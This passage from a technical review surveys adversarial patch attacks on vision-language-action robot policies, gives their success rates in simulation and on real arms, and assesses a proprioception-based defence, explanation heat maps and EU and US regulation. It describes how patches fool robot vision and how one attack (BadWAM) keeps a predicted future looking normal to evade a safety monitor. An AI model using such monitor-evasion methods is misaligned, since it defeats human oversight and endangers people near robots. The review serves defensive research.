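A classifier can make its prediction from the class token alone, but a robot's actions depend on where objects are, so a VLA passes the patch tokens to a language model together with the instruction. Many VLAs also use proprioception, the robot's measurements of its joint positions. The output for each time step is usually seven numbers: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA predicts one step at a time, while π0 predicts a chunk of several steps.

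A patch that disturbs some of the image tokens can therefore change all seven numbers, and the instruction may not correct the error. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs and found that four relied less on the instruction than on the image whenever the scene alone showed what to do.

After each movement the camera takes a new picture and the model decides again. This loop can correct small errors or let them build up. Suppose each step adds an error of d millimetres to the gripper's position, and the policy corrects a share k of the existing error e:

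$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d .$$

If a robot corrects a fraction k of its existing position error at each step while an attack adds d mm in the same direction, the error settles at d/k. With d = 2 and k = 0.2, it never exceeds 10 mm. Without correction, it reaches 100 mm after 50 steps, whereas random errors of 2 mm would partly cancel and typically reach only about 14 mm. A patch that stays in view can push the same way at every step, and it also weakens the correction if it disturbs the model's view of the gripper.

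In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested a non-adversarial disturbance in simulation. They replaced one input to OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, with an uninformative average during an early part of the task. In one group of tests, the gripper's distance from its normal path grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm as the task continued. In another, the distance shrank again towards the end. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four simpler control agents on 20 simulated tasks and found early or frequent perturbations especially harmful.

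Most attack studies measure success in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of the scene, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long has longer tasks with several stages.

### Patches in simulated scenes

Three studies tested whether a patch in the scene can make a robot fail. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in May, presented an attack designed to confuse the policy about where the robot's arm is. In August, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presented natural-looking patches that make the robot perform an action the attacker chooses, such as standing still. In November, *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented a patch that an attacker can place beneath a particular object to stop the robot from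 handling it.

The table gives average task success across the four LIBERO suites. The harmless patch is a random pattern or, in the tests by Han and colleagues, an ordinary picture. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

| Policy | Attacker's access | No patch | Harmless patch | Attack patch | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
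| OpenVLA | Full, to one of four versions | 74% | 68% | 0% | Fu and colleagues |
| UniVLA | None | 95% | 93% | 26% | Fu and colleagues |
| CronusVLA | None | 92% | 90% | 79% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Full | 77% | 61% | 0% | Han and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Predicted movements only | 77% | 61% | 14% | Han and colleagues |
| π0-FAST | Full | 86% | 79% | 0% | Han and colleagues |
| π0-FAST | Predicted movements only | 86% | 79% | 0% | Han and colleagues |
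| FastWAM | Full | 96% | 62% | 33% | Liu and colleagues |
| LaWAM | None | 99% | 92% | 37% | Liu and colleagues |
| Cosmos Policy | None | 99% | 86% | 39% | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96% | 88% | 50% | Liu and colleagues |
| π0 | None | 93% | 76% | 26% | Liu and colleagues |

An attacker with full access to an undefended VLA can make it fail almost every time, and access to a closely related model can be enough. Fu and colleagues built their patch using the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite, and it made the versions trained for the other three suites fail on at least 99.6% of attempts.

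Transfer to other designs is less predictable. With the patch in view, UniVLA completed none of the Object tasks but 75% of the Goal tasks. CronusVLA lost only 13 points on average. It uses several recent frames instead of one, which might help, but the study did not test this. Given these uneven results, the study's description of the weakness as universal is too strong. However, the patch that Liu and colleagues built on FastWAM did even more damage to π0, a model they had not used in building it.

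Any unfamiliar pattern in view would cause part of the damage. A random patch beneath the target object cut FastWAM's success from 96% to 62%, a drop more than half as large as the one the attack caused. The failure rates reported by Fu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues include tasks the robot would have failed anyway, so they overstate the effect of the attack.

The position of the patch also matters. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch from beneath the target object to three fixed places on the table, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of its tasks. The patch did less harm to FastWAM there than a random pattern did beneath the target.

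An attacker who controls where the patch goes can choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch beneath the second one. Across five policies and two versions of the patch, the robots completed 17 of 600 attempts. In about nine out of ten failures, they had handled the first object correctly. All six tasks came from the Long suite, which the researchers had also used to build the patch, so the attack might succeed less often on unfamiliar tasks.

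The patches of Han and colleagues gave the attacker a different kind of control, making the robot perform a movement the attacker had chosen. OpenVLA did so in 82% of steps with the full-access patch and in 67% with the patch built from predicted movements alone, compared with 25% without a patch. Building the second patch requires a very large number of queries, which an operator might notice. The patches resemble ordinary pictures and scored well on automatic measures of image quality, but the study did not ask people whether they would notice them. Compressing the camera images did not stop the attack. Even at the strongest setting, OpenVLA failed 90% of its tasks and π0-FAST failed all of them.

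### Tests on real robot arms

None of the results in the table come from a real robot. Fu and colleagues also built a patch from images of real workspaces and tested it in the simulator, where it reduced average success across their twelve models from 87% to 36%. Han and colleagues label one set of results "physical" because they built the patches with a model trained on real-world data, but those results also come from the simulator.

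Han and colleagues printed a patch and tested it on a Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the failure, but it covers one task, and they don't say how many trials they ran. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but they don't give success rates in the main paper.

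Wang, Li and Xu (2026) give the clearest figures in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They tested OpenVLA on picking up a yellow toy duck with a WidowX arm and placing it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without an adversarial patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate under attack could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The same type of attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 5% in simulation, so the attack may be weaker on real hardware, although the tasks differed.

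### Phantom arms

Wang and colleagues examined how these patches change the encoder's tokens. Some patches imitate the robot, so tokens at the patch's position look like those of a second arm. The *VLA-Hijack* patch suppresses robot features at the arm's actual position. In both cases, the model's representation of the robot no longer matches the robot's true position.

Other results support this account. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a plain picture of a robot arm cut OpenVLA's success rate from 74% to 50%, while a random pattern cut it only to 68%. The same picture hardly affected UniVLA or CronusVLA, so imitation alone is not always enough. The researchers' own attack had almost no effect on UniVLA once they removed the part that suppresses the real arm. Wang and colleagues instead required their attack to leave the robot's features intact. As they tightened this requirement, the attack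 became no more effective than random noise.

### A defence that checks the robot's position

An attacker who changes the picture does not change the readings of the robot's joint sensors. The defence of Wang and colleagues uses those readings to check the camera:

1. It calculates from the joint positions, the robot's shape and the camera's calibration where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image.
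2. It compares each image token with typical robot tokens and typical background tokens, and gives more weight to tokens that look like the robot.
3. It measures how far this weight lies from the expected position.

If w_k is the weight on token k and r_k is that token's distance from the nearest place where the robot should be, the score is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, r_k^2}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

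The score is zero when all the weight is on the real arm. If a patch five tokens away receives 10% of the weight, the score is √(0.1 × 25) = 1.6, and if it receives 60%, the score is 3.9. When the score exceeds a set threshold, the system uses SmoothGrad to find the pixels that contribute most to the mismatch. It then blocks the corresponding tokens from the encoder's attention, starting with the highest-ranked, until the score falls below the threshold or the system reaches a limit.

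The table gives average task success. The simulated results cover the four LIBERO suites, with 100 attempts per suite.

| Policy and attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA, seven kinds of patch | 0–5% | 61–65% |
| OpenVLA, image of a second arm | 4% | 60% |
| π0, no attack | 92% | 92% |
| π0, *VLA-Hijack* patch | 21% | 89% |
| π0, two other patches | 76–82% | 92% |
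| π0, image of a second arm | 45% | 83% |
| OpenVLA on the real arm, no attack | 95% | – |
| OpenVLA on the real arm, one patch | 25% | 80% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance and did not reduce average success on clean images. On the real arm, it detected the attack in all 20 attempts, and the robot completed 16 of them.

The system raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean frames with OpenVLA and 0.9% with π0. At the higher rate, a task of 200 frames would have about three false alarms. Each one only makes the system ignore a few image tokens for a moment, which does little harm, whereas a false alarm in a hospital would take up a radiologist's time.

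The check cannot detect an attack that changes how the model sees the objects but leaves the robot's appearance intact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such attacks may transfer poorly because they need detailed knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues' patch, published in the same month, casts doubt on that argument because it interferes with a chosen object and works on several policies. Neither study tested the defence against this patch, which might still trigger the alarm if it also disturbs the robot's features.

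The defence also depends on trustworthy joint sensors and accurate camera calibration. It detected a camera rotated by 5 degrees with an AUROC of about 0.95. That could help with maintenance, but an operator might mistake a knocked camera for an attack.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detection score and tried to keep it low. The patches either remained detectable or lost most of their effect. This is encouraging, but the test used only variants of one older attack on OpenVLA, and only one LIBERO suite.

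### Explanations in ordinary use

Several groups have adapted heat maps to robots without considering an attacker. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random regions of the camera images and measure how much the predicted action changes. Their method works like RISE, but weights each random mask by the squared change in the action and assigns that weight to the hidden regions.

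They tested it on π0.5, a successor to π0. Across 41 simulated tasks, success was lower when more of the highest-scoring regions lay on irrelevant background, with a correlation of −0.77. This could help developers find policies that rely on the wrong cues. But some tasks were unlike anything in the training data, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and make the model rely more on the background.

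Adding random noise to irrelevant parts of the image barely changed the maps, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.959 for attention maps. These figures come from the 5% of episodes in which the predicted actions had the smallest errors, so they probably overstate how stable the maps are in general. Computing one map took 5.18 seconds, about 65 times as long as the 0.079 seconds needed to compute an action.

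An explanation of the next movement can also miss what matters for the whole task. Kim and Park divided each task into phases and measured the importance of four inputs in each phase: two cameras, the joint readings and the instruction. They replaced selected inputs, reran the entire task, and recorded whether the robot still succeeded. To test the resulting ranking, they removed inputs in order of importance and scored the loss of success, with higher scores for larger losses. Their ranking scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for one based on the immediate change in movement and 0.28 for a random one.

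The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, so a single heat map could not describe the whole run. However, fully analyzing a five-phase task requires 2,688 simulated runs, all from the same starting position, which would be impractical on a real robot.

Other methods test whether highlighted regions affect the robot's behaviour. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) hides the regions and measures how much less likely the chosen action becomes. *VLA-Trace* (2026) replaces objects, parts of the robot or the background, then runs the task.

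### Explanations under attack

No one appears to have published a test of whether an attacker can control the heat map of a VLA. The closest example may be in *ARB4WM*, where Zhang, Tan and colleagues show a saliency map shifting under attack. The example covers one frame of one task, and the agent is not a VLA.

A world-action model's prediction of what will happen next offers another kind of explanation. A safety system could inspect this predicted future and stop the robot if it looks dangerous. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows why this may fail. Their digital attack on the camera images reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% in simulation. A second version also tried to keep the predicted future close to normal, and they report that it could remain effective while changing the prediction less. This resembles a joint attack on a classifier, since the output changes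 while the evidence a monitor would check still looks normal. They do not claim that a printed pattern could have the same effect.

Results from classifiers may not carry over to robots. A classifier's heat map explains the score of one class, but OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight steps of seven numbers at a time, so researchers have to choose which of these 56 values to explain. An explanation-only attack is also harder to define for a robot. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a robot's movement might change by only a millimetre per step, which could be harmless in one task and ruin another.

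The stream of frames could make an attack harder, because a printed patch cannot adapt to each new image and would have to control the heat map from many angles and distances. A monitor could also look for sudden changes between frames. But the attacker may need the robot to move wrongly only for a moment, and a monitor that averages over many frames could react too late.

People are unlikely to read the heat map before the robot moves. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes a scenario in which a surgical robot moves abnormally before the surgeon notices a problem. Engineers are more likely to use heat maps afterwards to find out why a robot failed, and a manipulated map could lead them to the wrong cause.

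Software can act on an explanation map in time if the map can be computed quickly enough, as Wang and colleagues' defence does with SmoothGrad. An attacker who could shift that map might make the defence block useful parts of the image and leave the patch visible. The researchers' tests with informed attackers targeted the robot's features and the detection score, so they don't show whether the map would withstand an attack.

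## Legal requirements and incident records

European law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against adversarial examples, but for most medical image software the requirement starts only in August 2028. US regulators already ask makers about attacks on AI models, although their main guidance on AI devices is still a draft. None of these rules explicitly requires makers to test explanations under attack. There appears to be no publicly confirmed adversarial attack on a medical imaging model or a robot vision system in everyday use, but the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

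### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out broad ethical principles. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act makes some of them binding for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law covers and an outside body must assess. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease from images is usually in the second group.

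The central duty is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Makers must take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

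The article does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until there is an agreed test, a maker could test against a mild attack, such as a few steps of PGD, and report a high score.

The transparency rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page require the maker's instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested and that users can expect, and to describe known circumstances that could change those levels. A hospital could then ask whether the stated robustness covers a white-box attacker or only random noise.

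The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not cover every attacker. It clearly includes an intruder who alters scans on a hospital network. It may not include a clinic that submits altered photographs to an insurer, because the clinic is allowed to submit images. A company that manipulates its own model's heat maps to pass an audit is not a third party, although it could break other rules, such as the duty to give users correct information.

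### When the European rules start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Date | What happens |
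|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, becomes mandatory |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product safety law can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I |
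| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for equivalent AI requirements to apply under the Machinery Regulation |

A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the system's start date can also keep selling the same model until the design changes significantly. A radiology product first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15, though medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

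The duties may also become narrower for medical devices. The amendment allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce overall protection, but device makers won't know the details until the Commission adopts the rules.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two relevant documents, and only one is final. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, covers devices that contain software, whether or not they connect to a network. It recommends that makers model likely threats, test the device's security and tell users about the remaining risks. The guidance is not binding, but part of it is based on section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires makers of "cyber devices"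 to have security plans and processes and to list their software components.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the document written specifically for AI, and the agency marks it as a draft and "not for implementation". Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion (fooling a model with altered inputs) among the risks that makers of cyber devices should address. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists six others, including data poisoning, model theft and performance drift.

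The FDA put a final version of the document on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. The security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in a guide it reviewed on 22 October 2026, after that fiscal year had ended.

The FDA appears to be questioning makers about security ahead of its formal guidance. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, even for some that do not connect to the internet. The law firm links this to the draft and to the FDA's recognition of an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices. Its examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so they don't show how often the FDA asks for tests with adversarial images.

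### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to robots that fall under machinery law, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where product-specific rules apply instead. The Commission must now add requirements reflecting those two articles to the Machinery Regulation.

Until then, robot makers must follow the general safety requirements in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, gives the January 2027 start date in its *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The 2026 amendment did not change that date.

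Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption" and to ensure that connecting another device does not create a hazard. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that a European standard, EN 50742, sets out these requirements in more detail. The standard is meant to stop outside interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions.

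This section is a poor fit for a printed adversarial patch because the patch does not connect to the robot or change its software, and the camera correctly records what is in front of it. Section 1.2.1 fits better because it requires control systems, where the circumstances and risks warrant it, to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. After the robot trials published in 2026, a maker would find it hard to argue that such a patch was unforeseeable.

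A robot may count as withstanding the attempt even if it fails to complete its task. A patch that makes an arm swing towards a worker clearly creates a hazard, but one that makes it stop may not. A maker could therefore meet much of the requirement with guards, force limits and emergency stops that do not depend on the camera. The regulation also allows for cases where the state of the art makes full protection impossible, though the design must then come as close as it can. This is sensible for safety, but a compliant robot may still have a vision model that is easy to fool.

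### Explanations in the rules

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not require a heat map. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. They must also describe any technical measures that help users interpret the output as part of human oversight. The article does not require the maker to show that an explanation is faithful, or that it stays the same when someone alters the image.

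A regulator could try to derive such a duty from Article 15. A heat map on a radiologist's screen is arguably one of the system's outputs, and the article protects outputs from manipulation. But the article describes adversarial examples as inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, which an explanation-only attack does not do. A joint attack fits that description, but a maker could test only for the wrong label and never check the map. Since the duties do not apply yet, no regulator has had to choose between these readings.

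In the US, both FDA documents are non-binding, so neither can require a test of explanations under attack. In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers consider whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. A maker could do this by asking radiologists to read cases with the ordinary heat maps. Such a study would show how radiologists respond to manipulated maps only if the maker included some.

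The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. The requirement applies "where relevant" to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", and it is unclear whether that includes a robot policy that stops learning before sale. A comprehensible explanation is also not necessarily faithful, since a false explanation can be easy to understand.

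A careful maker can do more than any of these rules requires. The case for testing heat maps is strongest when the maker presents them as a way for doctors to catch errors. If an attack can change the diagnosis while the map still looks normal, the maker's account of human oversight would be wrong when doctors most need to catch an error.

### Confirmed incidents

None of the examples that the FDA gives in the background to its cybersecurity guidance involves altering an image to fool a model. The WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital forced patients to go elsewhere. The guidance also mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of vulnerabilities in widely used software and hardware components.

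The examples illustrate general security risks and are not a survey of attacks on AI. They are also skewed towards attacks that are easy to notice, such as ransomware, where the attacker reveals the attack to get paid. Someone who alters an X-ray has a reason to hide the change, because they want the hospital to treat the result as genuine.

To confirm an adversarial attack, someone has to notice that the output is wrong, suspect manipulation and still have the exact file that the model received. Manipulation is hard to suspect because models also make ordinary errors. If a model misreads 5,000 of 100,000 images and an attacker causes 10 more errors, only about 1 error in 500 is due to the attack. An attack that changes only the explanation is even less likely to be detected, because the diagnosis is still correct and people may not look for a cause.

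Incident records also have gaps. In the US, makers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but individual doctors generally don't have to. A report that a device missed a tumour would not mention an attack unless someone had already found one. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news coverage, so they contain little about cases that a hospital or company settles privately.

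A simple calculation shows how much the record can hide. If N attacks take place and each has a chance q of becoming a public, confirmed case, the chance that the record contains none is approximately

$$P(0) \approx e^{-Nq} .$$

Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose people notice 10% of attacks, recognize 20% of those as deliberate and publish 25% of the cases they recognize. Then q, the chance that an attack is published, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005. With these invented rates, the chance of an empty record is about 61% after 100 attacks and 5% after 600. If q were 0.5, even six attacks would be unlikely to leave an empty record.

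An attack is probably easier to confirm on a robot than in a hospital, because an altered scan can look the same as the original, whereas a printed patch is a physical object that an investigator might find at the scene. The robot's own records may help less than expected. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software, but a printed patch doesn't change the software. In some autonomous machines, safety systems must also be able to record data on their own decisions, and makers keep this data for a year. However, the data is used only to show authorities that the machine complies, so it is unlikely to reach a public database.

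An empty incident record is still some evidence that attacks causing obvious harm are infrequent, particularly on widely used systems. It is much weaker evidence about rare, targeted fraud or attacks on robot policies that few businesses use yet.

### Easier routes for an attacker

Adversarial attacks may also be rare because attackers have simpler options. Someone with a stolen hospital password may be able to change a written report, delete a scan or attach it to the wrong patient. These methods don't require a substitute model or a perturbation that survives compression, and they work whichever AI system the hospital uses. An edited report can also mislead a doctor who never looks at the AI's output. For an attacker who wants money, ransomware pays more directly than a wrong diagnosis.

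An intruder who can send commands to a robot's controller does not need to confuse its camera, and a saboteur standing next to the robot could block its view or damage it.

This argument is convincing for attackers who can already get inside the system. It is weaker for someone who controls only the input, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer. The clinic leaves no suspicious login, because submitting images is part of its normal business. A warehouse visitor might likewise be able to put a sticker on a shelf without access to the robot's network. For these attackers, an adversarial image may be the easiest method of attack.

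Ordinary security measures protect against only some adversarial attacks. The FDA's guidance recommends controls such as authentication, data integrity checks and event logging. If a scanner digitally signs each image and the AI software verifies the signature, the software can reject a scan altered in transit, however small the change. This requires no knowledge of the attack and protects both the prediction and the heat map. It does not help when the attacker changes the scene before the camera records it, or when the sender is the attacker.
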